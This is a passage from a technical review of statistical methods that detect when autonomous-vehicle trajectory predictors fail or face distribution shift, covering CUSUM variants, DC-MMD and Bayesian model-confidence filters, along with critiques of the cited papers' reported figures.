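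Controlled studies disagree about whether people drive differently around automated vehicles. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), 18 people drove near a car that appeared automated but had a human driver, and they accepted smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found no difference in how people overtook when the approaching car was automated rather than human-driven. It points out that the two earlier experiments that found smaller gaps had told participants how the automated vehicle behaves, while experiments that gave no such information found no significant difference. The effect may therefore depend on what people believe about automated vehicles, and these beliefs could change quickly after a well-publicised crash.

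The evidence on following distance is also hard to interpret. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several real-world datasets in which people follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones, but also a study in which only people who trusted the technology did so. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the shorter distances reflect changed behaviour at all. The mix of vehicles may be a confound, because people follow vans and trucks more closely than cars, and *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) notes that few studies separate this from adaptation to automation. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed their driving, but in different ways, so the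 average size of the effect remained unclear.

For pedestrians, *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a greater intention to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles, but stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites three experiments on real roads. In one, pedestrians felt less comfortable crossing in front of an apparently automated car, and in the other two they crossed much as usual.

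Even a small response can grow if developers keep retraining on its results. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative when acting on it changes the outcome. If $\theta$ stands for the predictor's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the traffic that results from using it, repeated retraining can settle only at a point that satisfies

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

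where $\ell$ is the training loss and $z$ an observation. As an invented example, let 10% of drivers cut in ahead of human-driven cars, and let the planner leave more room when the predictor forecasts more cut-ins. If a forecast rate of $r$ leads to an actual rate of $0.1+0.5r$, the first predictor forecasts 10% and the vehicle meets 15%. After retraining, the forecast is 15% and the rate becomes 17.5%, then 18.75%, and eventually 20%. A reference distribution from before deployment would differ from the traffic at every round, although no individual driver had done anything strange.

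The planner's actions also affect what it observes within seconds. If the vehicle waiting to turn left edges forward, the oncoming driver may brake in response, and the forecast that the driver would hold their speed then fails. A vehicle that slows down after an alarm may prompt others to overtake or cut in, causing more forecast errors that keep the alarm active. Designers can reduce these errors by making the forecast depend on the vehicle's own plan, provided the predictor has learned how people respond to what the vehicle does.

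### Mode-Aware CUSUM

Guo and Su's monitors model ordinary errors as two modes, one of small errors and one of large errors, instead of a single distribution. For Mode-Aware CUSUM (2025), they fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the logarithm of the average displacement error. The high-error mode contained 5.9% of the predictor GRIP++'s errors on NGSIM's motorways and 22.5% on ApolloScape's city streets. It contained 42.3% of the errors of another predictor, FQA, on the same city streets. Replacing the predictor in a software update can therefore change the distribution of ordinary errors even if the traffic stays the same.

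The number of nearby road users, their speeds and the look of the map hardly changed when the mode switched, so Guo and Su infer the mode from the errors. For each new error $e_t$, the monitor takes four steps:

1. It selects the mode $m$ with the larger $\pi_m f_m(e_t)$, where $\pi_m$ is the share of ordinary errors in that mode and $f_m$ is their density.
2. It calculates a threshold from the standard deviation $\hat\sigma_m$ of the last 50 errors it assigned to that mode:
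$$h_m=\frac{2}{(r_m\hat\sigma_m)^2}\ln\frac{1-\beta_m}{\alpha_m}$$
It then moves the mode's working threshold a tenth of the way towards $h_m$. Here $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are the target rates of false alarms and misses, and $r_m$ is a tuning setting.
3. It adds $\ln\big(g(e_t)/f_m(e_t)\big)$ to that mode's own running sum, which resets at zero as in ordinary CUSUM. If the density $g$ after the change is unknown, it uses $f_m$ moved upwards by 1.
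4. It raises an alarm if the sum reaches the working threshold.

The threshold formula is odd because it divides an amount of evidence by the evidence expected per sample, which would normally give a delay in samples rather than a threshold. It also sets a lower threshold for noisier modes. Guo and Su leave the formal false-alarm guarantee under mode switching to a companion paper.

Over 5,000 simulated runs, the monitor had a shorter average detection delay than a single-distribution CUSUM. When the next mode depended on the current one, the delay fell from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. When the mode never switched, it fell only from 12.3 to 11.8. When modes switched independently at each step, it fell from 13.8 to 12.9. That is a 6.5% improvement, although the paper gives 14.6%. The gain is therefore largest when modes tend to persist but do change.

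The false-alarm figures are harder to interpret. In the first of those comparisons, the mean time to false alarm was about 2,200 steps, or 3.7 minutes at ten steps a second. A separate test measured the effect of knowing $g$. The delay was 8.2 steps with $g$ known and 12.4 with it unknown, and the false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in both cases. If that rate is per step, a false alarm would come about every 29 steps.

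A more basic weakness is that the monitor infers the mode from the same error it then tests. In an invented example, the low-error mode has a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and holds 80% of ordinary errors. The high-error mode has a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. The monitor will assign any error above about 1.8 metres to the high-error mode. If the predictor fails on a quiet motorway and its errors jump from 1 metre to 3, they will equal the mean of the high-error mode. With $g$ set to $f_m$ moved up by 1 metre, each of these errors adds −0.78 to the sum, so the failure counts as evidence of normal driving. If the monitor had selected the low-error mode from the type of road instead, each error would have added about 17.

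### DC-MMD

Guo and Su's 2026 method, data-driven cumulative maximum mean discrepancy (DC-MMD), also uses the order in which errors occur. It treats ordinary errors as a hidden Markov process, in which an unobserved mode switches between low and high with fixed probabilities and the current mode determines the distribution of the error.

The fitted switching probabilities are 0.15 for cars following each other on a motorway, 0.32 for stop-and-go traffic, 0.50 for junctions with traffic lights, 0.88 for junctions without them and 0.91 for areas crowded with pedestrians. However, the paper is inconsistent about what these numbers measure. Its text associates high values with frequent switching, but a caption defines the values as the probability of staying in the same mode. A mode in the pedestrian areas lasts an average of 1.1 steps under the first reading and 11 under the second.

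Comparing pairs of consecutive errors lets the monitor detect changes in how often the mode switches, even when the distribution of single errors stays the same. For example, half of all errors might be high on each of two roads. If the mode on the first road switches with probability 0.5 at each step, low-low, low-high, high-low and high-high pairs each make up 25%. If the probability on the second road is 0.1, 45% of pairs are low-low, 45% are high-high and only 10% are mixed.

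The monitor processes the errors in blocks:

1. It collects a block of 50 errors and forms the 49 pairs $x=(e_{t-1},e_t)$.
2. It measures the distance $D$ between the pairs in the block and a reference set of pairs from the training data:
$$D^2=\overline{k}(\text{block, block})+\overline{k}(\text{reference, reference})-2\,\overline{k}(\text{block, reference})$$
Here $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between two sets of pairs. The similarity of two pairs is 1 if they are identical, 0.61 if they are 0.8 apart and close to zero if they are far apart.
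3. It updates a running sum, $W\leftarrow\max(0,\,W+D-\zeta)$, with an offset $\zeta$ of 0.05.
4. It raises an alarm if $W$ exceeds a threshold, and otherwise starts a new block.

A single sensor glitch affects at most two of the 49 pairs, and because similarity can't fall below zero, it can change $D$ only slightly, by at most about 0.06, however large the error. The monitor also works without a description of what errors look like after a change. But $D$ rises for any difference from the reference, so a stretch of unusually small errors can also trigger an alarm.

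The offset should make $W$ drift downwards in ordinary driving. Guo and Su set it to the average distance for ordinary blocks, which makes the average evidence zero. Designers would therefore probably need a somewhat larger offset to keep false alarms rare.

A hidden Markov process with fixed switching probabilities is stationary in the long run, and DC-MMD's reference depends on this. The method therefore allows for errors that switch between modes, but not for a change in how often they switch. By Guo and Su's figures, driving from a motorway into a crowded city centre changes the switching probability from 0.15 to 0.91. Unless the reference contains these scenes in the same proportions as the recent drive, an ordinary trip could look like a distribution shift.

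The table compares DC-MMD with other monitors on the same errors. The first three columns give AUROC, and the last gives the average delay in simulations with normally distributed errors.

| Monitor | Motorway | Mixed city | Dense city | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 17.5 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 26.9 |
| CUSUM, mixture | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 36.2 |
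| CUSUM, single normal | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 41.4 |
| One error at a time | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 59.4 |

At 95% detection, DC-MMD's false-alarm rates were 24%, 31% and 39%, so it is the best of the group but still far from a usable alarm by itself. It copes better with occasional very large errors. When Guo and Su drew errors from a distribution with many more extreme values, its delay grew by 18%, against 52% for CUSUM with a single normal distribution. (The paper's text gives a smaller increase of 9%, which its own delays contradict.)

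Two other comparisons weaken the case for the added complexity. When the distribution after the change was unknown, the simple version of CUSUM that assumes a minimum shift had a delay of 16.4, slightly shorter than DC-MMD's 16.7. Mode-Aware CUSUM's AUROC was 0.93 and 0.95 in its own paper but between 0.77 and 0.88 in this one. The two papers created their shifted scenes differently, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing methods within each paper.

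The delays don't fit the block length. As described, DC-MMD can raise an alarm only at the end of a block of 50 errors. A change at the start of a block can't raise an alarm until about 50 steps later, so a worst-case average of 17.5 steps is impossible. If the 17.5 is in blocks, the delay is 876 steps, or 88 seconds at ten steps a second. If it is in steps, the delay is under 2 seconds, and the experiments must have used much shorter blocks or a window that moves forward one error at a time, which a note in the paper mentions.

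Guo and Su report these delays at a mean time to false alarm of "about 2". That can't be a number of steps either, because the mean time is at least the block length, 50 steps, by their theorem. It also can't be 2 blocks if the delay is 17.5 blocks, because the monitor would then raise alarms sooner in ordinary driving than after a change.

The 2025 paper gives the mean time to false alarm as a base-10 logarithm, so "about 2" may mean $10^2=100$ steps. At ten steps a second, that would be a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. But the test with an unknown distribution used a value of "about 1", which would mean 10 steps, again below the theorem's minimum. The ranking of the monitors may still hold, but the published figures don't establish how quickly DC-MMD would react on a road or how often it would be wrong.

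### When the reference follows a slow drift

Another way to handle changing conditions is to keep updating the reference from recent errors. A common rule moves the reference mean $\mu_t$ a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards each new error:

$$\mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\lambda\,(e_t-\mu_{t-1})$$

If the average error rises steadily by $c$ per sample, the reference eventually rises at the same rate, $c/\lambda$ below it. A gradually failing predictor that raises the average error by one standard deviation per minute would leave the reference only 0.17 standard deviations behind, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and ten samples a second. The last two columns give the average evidence per sample in a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation.

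| Time since the drift began | Rise in average error | Evidence, fixed reference | Evidence, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.34 |
| 1 minute | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 5 minutes | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.33 |

With the fixed reference and a threshold of 10.5, the monitor raises the alarm after roughly 40 seconds. With the moving reference, the evidence stays negative however large the errors become, so the monitor will probably never detect the failure. The same is true of any drift slower than three standard deviations a minute.

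The moving reference still detects a sudden shift of one standard deviation, in about 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. If designers make it adapt ten times faster, with $\lambda=0.1$, it absorbs the sudden shift too, so the evidence averages above zero for only about seven samples and adds up to less than 2. Bayesian filters that forget old observations and conformal methods that widen their forecast regions after misses face a similar trade-off.

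Guo and Su's methods keep their error distributions fixed, so they don't absorb drift in quite this way. In Mode-Aware CUSUM, slowly growing errors can pass from the low-error mode into the high-error mode, where they look ordinary. DC-MMD doesn't detect drift that keeps the distance $D$ below the offset $\zeta$. It can also divide the evidence by the blocks' recent variability, so an erratic failure could lower its own score.

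Designers can run a second CUSUM with a fixed reference alongside the adaptive one, or limit how far the adaptive reference can move from its original value. In the example, a limit of one standard deviation would allow an alarm after about 100 seconds. The limit has to be wide enough to cover the difference between motorways and junctions, and a failure that stays within it will go undetected.

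## Bayesian belief about which model fits

The monitors described so far compare recent errors with a description of ordinary driving and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. A Bayesian monitor instead assigns probabilities to several explanations of what a road user is doing and updates those probabilities with every observation. The planner can use them without waiting for an alarm, for example by leaving more room around a driver whose behaviour fits the predictor's model badly.

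### The time since the last change

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates a probability for every possible time of the last change, whereas CUSUM gives no probability that a change has happened. The method tracks the run length $r_t$, the number of steps since the last change. At each step, the run either grows by one or ends, which sets $r_t$ to zero. The hazard rate $H$ is the probability that the run ends at this step. If $H$ is constant at $1/\lambda$, runs last $\lambda$ steps on average.

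With $e_t$ as the prediction error at step $t$, the recursion is

$$P(r_t,e_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_t\mid r_{t-1})\;P(e_t\mid r_{t-1},\text{errors in that run})\;P(r_{t-1},e_{1:t-1})$$

where $P(r_t\mid r_{t-1})$ is $1-H$ if the run grows, $H$ if it ends and zero otherwise. The monitor makes a separate forecast of the next error for each candidate run length, using only the errors since that run began. Run lengths with good forecasts gain probability, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one.

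In an invented example, errors are known from a long run to be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The monitor's prior for the mean after a change is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The errors then jump to 3 and stay there. The table gives the probability that the old run is still going.

| Errors of 3 so far | Hazard 1/100 | Hazard 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
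| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

At ten errors a second, these hazards correspond to an average of one change every 10 seconds and one every 17 minutes. The lower hazard delays detection by only about one observation, because this shift is large and each error is strong evidence of it.

When the hazard is constant, the formula gives $r_t=0$ a probability of exactly $H$ whatever the errors are, because the newest error counts the same whether the run ends or continues. Evidence of a change appears only afterwards, as a rising probability of short runs. A monitor should therefore base its alarm on a quantity such as the probability that the run is shorter than ten steps.

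The monitor can also use the run lengths to forecast. As *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) explains, it averages the forecasts for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so old data lose their influence soon after a change. The list of run lengths grows by one at every step, but *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Adams and MacKay suggested dropping the least probable ones.

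The designers must supply the hazard and a distribution for what might follow a change, neither of which CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee requires. The method also assumes that the data within each run are independent and identically distributed, according to *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023). Correlated errors violate this assumption, as they do CUSUM's, and make the monitor too certain.

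### Matching a car's history to driving policies

A driver who kept to the lane for a minute and began to turn a second ago has produced sixty times as much evidence for lane-keeping as for turning. Change points let a predictor discount the older evidence. Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction*, assume that every nearby driver is following one of a small set of policies, such as following a lane, changing lanes or turning at a junction. Engineers write the policies by hand, and each policy reacts to other vehicles. The system takes four steps:

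1. It splits each car's observed history at the change points.
2. It estimates which policy the car was following in each segment.
3. It calculates the probability of each policy the car might now be following.
4. It samples a policy for every car, simulates what happens next, and picks the policy for its own vehicle with the highest expected reward.

Galceran and colleagues limit their policies to regular, rule-abiding traffic, partly to save computation. Sampling from everything drivers could do produces many improbable cases, including drivers who break traffic rules. They add a statistical test to detect behaviour that none of the policies explains, such as driving in the wrong direction or swerving out of the lane.

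Suppose the log-probabilities of a car's latest segment are −12 under "keep lane", −18 under "turn right" and −40 under "change lane", and the three policies start with equal probabilities. "Keep lane" then has a probability of 99.8%. If all three log-probabilities were lower by 100, it would still have 99.8%, although the car's behavior would be very improbable under every policy. Detecting this requires a separate test that compares the log-probabilities themselves with those of ordinary cars.

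Galceran and colleagues evaluated the system on recorded traffic, then in one traffic scenario both in simulation and on a real autonomous car. There is less evidence for the anomaly test. A reader's online summary of the 2015 version of the work, *Galceran, Cunningham, Eustice, Olson, 2015* (2016), mentions three recorded trajectories, two of bicycles and one of a bus. Three trajectories are enough to demonstrate the test but not to establish its hit rate, and measuring its false-alarm rate would require many ordinary cars. The system also considered only vehicles within 50 metres, so it would not yet have been tracking the oncoming car in the left turn when the autonomous car decided to go.

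### Model confidence

A single number can replace the list of policies if it measures how closely a person follows one model. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model of nearly rational behaviour. Each action $u$ in situation $x$ has a value $Q(x,u)$, which measures how well it serves the person's assumed goal, and people choose better actions more often:

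$$P(u\mid x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. Researchers traditionally call $\beta$ the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as confidence in the model, because someone who looks irrational may be avoiding an obstacle the robot can't see.

In their example, a person walks towards a known goal, and the value of a step is minus the total distance walked if the person takes that step and then goes straight to the goal. From 5 metres away, a one-metre step forwards gives a total of 5 metres, a step sideways 6.1 and a step backwards 7. If these four directions are the only choices, the probabilities are:

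| | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.99997 |
| Left (or right) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.00002 |
| Backwards | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.000000002 |

One sidestep is nearly 15,000 times as probable at $\beta=0.05$ as at $\beta=10$, so the robot can lose confidence in the model almost at once. It keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and applies Bayes' rule after every action:

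$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid x;\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid x;\beta')\,b(\beta')}$$

Suppose the planner combines two models, a good one with a prior probability of 0.9 and a uniform one that gives each of ten actions a probability of 0.1. If the good model gives every observed action a probability of only 0.02, each observation divides the odds in that model's favour by five. Over three observations, the odds fall from 9 to 1.8, 0.36 and then 0.07, and the belief in the good model falls from 0.9 to 0.64, 0.26 and then 0.07. The combined forecast probability of such an action rises from 0.028 to 0.095. The planner will then account for a wider spread of possible futures and keep its distance, without an alarm being triggered.

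Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. The drone rejected any plan with an estimated collision risk above 1%. They compared the inferred $\beta$ with fixed values of 0.05 and 10 in three situations:

- When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions performed similarly.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and came less close to people than either fixed version. It also reached its destination faster.
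- When people walked to two known goals and then an unknown one, the three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

The results support the idea, though under easy conditions. The drone met one person at a time, a motion-capture system measured positions about 235 times a second, and the replayed walkers couldn't react to the drone. A plan's total risk can also exceed the 1% limit, because the planner uses the highest risk at any single moment instead of the risk over the whole path. In the extreme case of ten independent moments with a 0.9% risk each, a plan would pass the limit with a total risk of 8.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

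### Why a long good record slows the response

Bayes' rule gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence. Say the good and uniform models start at even odds, and the next 50 actions are each four times as probable under the good one. The odds grow to $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$ to 1. If the driver's behaviour then changes so that every action favours the uniform model by 5 to 1, returning to even odds takes

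$$\frac{50\ln 4}{\ln 5}\approx 43\text{ actions}$$

At ten observations a second, the five seconds of good behaviour delay the response by 4.3 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 65 metres. An hour of good behaviour would delay it by most of an hour. CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting at zero, and a Bayesian filter can avoid it by forgetting. Before each observation, it moves the belief a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way back to the starting belief $b_0$:

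$$b\;\leftarrow\;(1-\varepsilon)\,b+\varepsilon\, b_0$$

This is equivalent to a change-point model with hazard rate $\varepsilon$. It is exactly right for a driver whose model is redrawn at random from $b_0$ with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a starting belief of 0.5, the odds in the example level off at about 150 to 1, and it takes three contrary actions, rather than 43, to bring them back to roughly even. Fisac and colleagues apply a similar smoothing step to $\beta$.

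Forgetting makes the filter more sensitive to sensor glitches. A single faulty reading that favours the uniform model by 15,000 to 1 makes no practical difference to odds of $10^{30}$, but it cuts odds of 150 to 0.01. Three ordinary actions later the belief is back above one half, so the filter recovers quickly from a glitch, but it will recover just as quickly after a driver really does swerve.

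Belief in a model recovers more slowly when normal behaviour is harder to distinguish from the alternative. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) calculates how long a robot would need to raise its belief that a person walks nearly straight from 0.1 to 0.9, when the alternative is walking in random directions. It would take 3.2 seconds if the person walked perfectly straight, but 11.2 seconds if they veered as far as was still likely under the model.

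### Drivers who respond to the vehicle

Fisac and colleagues assume that people ignore the robot, which is a poor assumption for merging traffic. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) models each encounter between two cars as a game with a leader and a follower. The follower plans around the leader's actions, and the leader accounts for this in its own plan. The other driver's role is unknown, so the vehicle keeps a joint belief over that role and $\beta$, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20.

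The belief controls a safety layer that takes over from the planner when a collision may soon become unavoidable. A conventional version guards against anything the other car could physically do in the next two seconds, so it intervenes often. Tian and colleagues' version discards the other driver's least probable paths and guards against the remaining range of steering and acceleration. When confidence is low for both roles, hardly any path is improbable enough to discard, so the safety layer again guards against nearly everything the other car could physically do.

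They simulated 20 encounters for each combination of driver and scenario. The table shows how often the safety layer overrode the planner, apparently as a percentage of time steps.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, with confidence | Motorway, worst case | Motorway, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
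| Ignores the vehicle | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Interventions fell sharply for drivers who fit the model and barely fell for those who don't, as one would want. No encounter in the table ended in a collision, but 20 encounters without a collision are compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

When $\beta$ was removed, the vehicle relied entirely on the game model and collided in 25% of roundabout encounters with the driver who ignored it. With $\beta$ but no game model, it never collided, yet it overrode the planner 24.7% of the time for a driver who behaved just as the full method predicted. Confidence stayed low throughout because the simpler model couldn't represent a driver making room. Persistently low confidence can therefore be a sign that the model is too simple, even when every driver is behaving normally.

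Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The unsafe regions from their method were considerably smaller than the worst-case ones, and drivers entered them less often. Drivers still entered them in some encounters, so on a real road the safety layer would sometimes intervene in what people consider normal driving.

### Widening a neural predictor's forecasts

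Neural predictors have no $\beta$, but many output a normal distribution whose spread can serve the same purpose. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) use Trajectron++, a neural predictor that accounts for the map and nearby road users. They divide the covariance of its forecast actions by $\beta$, which ranges from 0.03 to 1. A $\beta$ of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a $\beta$ of 0.03 makes its standard deviations 5.8 times as large.

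The belief starts evenly divided between the two extremes. For an action with two components, steering rate and acceleration, and a normalised squared residual $d^2$, the evidence for the wide forecast over the original one is

$$\frac{P(u\mid\beta_{\text{low}})}{P(u\mid\beta=1)}=\beta_{\text{low}}\;e^{(1-\beta_{\text{low}})\,d^2/2}$$

With $\beta_{\text{low}}=0.03$, a perfectly forecast action favours the original forecast by 33 to 1. The evidence is neutral at a $d^2$ of about 7.2, which only 2.7% of ordinary actions exceed if the forecast is right. At a $d^2$ of 20, it favours the wide forecast by about 490 to 1. The formula also explains why Nakamura and Bansal found that confidence returned more slowly with a higher $\beta_{\text{low}}$. At 0.1, a perfectly forecast action favours the original by only 10 to 1.

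The vehicle uses the widened forecast to compute a reachable set, which contains every position the other car could reach in the next three seconds. If the planned path crosses this set, the vehicle brakes. Nakamura and Bansal tested this on two scenes from nuScenes, with the automated vehicle approaching at 21 metres per second (76 km/h) in both.

| Scene | Distance to stop line at detection, with confidence | Without confidence | Result without confidence |
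|---|---|---|---|
| Driver makes a U-turn from the far lane | 52.5 m | 10.5 m | Collision |
| Driver runs a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m | Collision |

Stopping from that speed takes 22 metres even at the maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared, so without the confidence estimate the vehicle could not have stopped in time. With the estimate, it gained about two seconds in each scene and stopped before the line at less than half the maximum braking. But the researchers picked these scenes because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and they tuned $\beta_{\text{low}}$ by hand until the vehicle drove safely in both. They didn't measure how often the method would brake unnecessarily.

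Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025) did measure it in *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set*. They trained the AutoBot predictor on Singapore traffic and tested it in Singapore and Boston. Recorded drives contain almost no collisions, so they created unsafe plans by altering the vehicle's path until it reached a crossing point at the same moment as another road user. Their basic monitor takes a reachable set from the predictor's output and enlarges it by a fixed factor calculated from recorded data. A filter like Nakamura and Bansal's then widens the set when confidence falls, with $\beta$ between 0.3 and 1.

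| Monitor | Singapore: false alarms | Singapore: missed collisions | Boston: false alarms | Boston: missed collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 8.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| With filter | 15.6% | 0% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Filter, switching to a set limited by the predicted controls | 13.4% | 0% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Filter, switching to the physical worst case | 24.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Physical worst case throughout | 43.7% | 0% | 45.4% | 0% |

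In Boston, which was unfamiliar to the predictor, the filter nearly halved the missed collisions and nearly doubled the false alarms. The sample is small, however. The Boston percentages are consistent with a test set of 54 unsafe cases, which would mean the filter reduced the misses from seven to four. In Singapore, where the predictor had trained, the filter apparently caught one more of the 33 collisions and flagged another 7% of safe plans.

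A filter that responded specifically to distribution shift should have widened its forecasts more in Boston, but false alarms rose more in Singapore. The starting belief may be part of the reason. Each newly detected road user begins with even odds, which puts $\beta$ at 0.65, so the monitor widens the forecast before it has any evidence that the forecast is wrong. The versions that switch do so when $\beta$ is below 0.75, so they treat every new road user as poorly understood until a few observations raise $\beta$.

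Chakraborty and colleagues also tested Nakamura and Bansal's method, which missed 36% of the collisions in Singapore and 56% in Boston. These results are weak evidence about the Bayesian filter itself, because Chakraborty and colleagues' reachable set allowed for only the central 3% of the predicted range of controls at full confidence, whereas Nakamura and Bansal had used 7.5%. Even when widened several times over, a range that narrow still excludes many controls that are plausible under the prediction. The size of the set at full confidence seems to have mattered more than the method for adjusting it.

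### Confidence inside a planner

In BIBeR, a planner that Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, tested in a simulator called nuPlan, confidence decides how far to trust the game. A neural predictor first gives each nearby car five possible paths with probabilities. BIBeR then adjusts those probabilities over ten rounds, in which each car in turn favours the paths that score best given what the others are likely to do. A path's weight $w$ changes with its reward $R$ and the confidence $c$ in that driver:

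$$w\leftarrow w\,e^{cR}$$

If one path's reward is 2 higher than another's, a round at full confidence multiplies its relative weight by 7.4, while a round at a confidence of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.2. Low confidence therefore keeps the forecast close to the predictor's original. To set the confidence $c$, BIBeR compares the car's observed position with the most likely paths before and after the game, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the adjusted forecast is better.

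BIBeR scored 70.0 out of 100 on 30 difficult lane-change scenarios with realistic simulated traffic, 11% higher than the 63.4 scored by the planner that supplies its candidate paths. On randomly chosen scenes it scored 86.5, below that planner's 89.5. These scores are for the whole system. When Distelzweig and colleagues switched off only the confidence estimate, the time-to-collision score fell in both kinds of scene, and the other scores showed no consistent trend. So the estimate probably makes the planner somewhat safer, but it doesn't explain the 11% gain.

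### When every listed model is wrong

All of these methods calculate probabilities by comparing models with each other:

$$P(M_i\mid\text{data})=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{data}\mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule covers only the models on the list. If every model gives the data a probability a million times too low, that factor cancels and the models' posterior probabilities stay the same. A Bayesian monitor can therefore assign a probability near 1 to the best model on the list even when all of them are bad.

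This objection applies to BIBeR because it compares only two options. If a car ends up 3 metres from the adjusted forecast and 4 metres from the original, and the assumed standard deviation is 0.5 metres, even starting odds become $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million to 1, in favour of the adjusted forecast. BIBeR then applies the adjusted forecast at almost full strength, even though that forecast was wrong by six standard deviations.

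Bansal and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a person and a wheeled robot. The robot's model contained two goals, and the person walked straight between them towards a third. Every step was about equally probable under both goals, so the belief favoured neither. The Bayesian forecast gave too little probability to the space between the goals, and the robot's planned path led to a collision. The individual steps did not look strange. If the goals lie 45 degrees to either side, a step straight ahead has 61% of the probability density of a step directly at a goal, under the spread Bansal and colleagues assumed. But ten such steps in a row have less than 1% of the density of ten steps at a goal.

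The usual reply is to add a catch-all to the list, such as the uniform model or a very low $\beta$. This works well when the other models do worse than chance, as in Fisac and colleagues' coffee-spill test, but less well when a model is bad but still better than chance. If a model gives each observed action a probability of 0.12 and the catch-all gives it 0.10, then after 50 actions the odds favour the model by 9,100 to 1. An accurate model might have given each of those actions 0.5, so beating a uniform distribution does not show that a forecast is accurate enough for a vehicle to rely on when turning left.

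The standard also depends on the range of accelerations the designers choose for the uniform model, which is arbitrary. A uniform model has a density of 0.05 if it covers −10 to 10 metres per second squared, and 0.125 if it covers −4 to 4. A predictor that gives the observed accelerations a density of 0.08 fits better than the first model and worse than the second, so the choice of range can determine whether the vehicle relies on its predictor.

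Nakamura and Bansal's catch-all is a wider version of the same forecast, with the same centre, rather than a uniform distribution. An action 20 standard deviations from the centre of the original forecast is still 3.5 standard deviations from the centre of the wider one. Confidence in the original forecast will correctly fall, but the widened set may still not include what the driver is doing.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) address misspecified hypotheses in robots that learn from human demonstrations and physical corrections. Tian and colleagues cite this work and that of Fisac and colleagues for monitors that detect when a model of a person is misspecified. The general approach is to infer $\beta$ jointly with the person's goal. $\beta$ is high for a goal that explains the person's actions well, so if it is low for every goal, the true one is probably missing from the list. This is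 more informative than a belief over goals alone, whose probabilities must sum to one even when no goal fits.

But the joint belief in effect gives each goal its own catch-all, so it has the same weakness with models that are only slightly better than chance. It also can't detect a missing goal while a listed one predicts the same actions. A person walking to an unlisted shop just beyond a listed bus stop will look rational until they pass the stop. A driver who slows near a corner to look for an address fits "turn right" well, so confidence in that wrong intention will rise.

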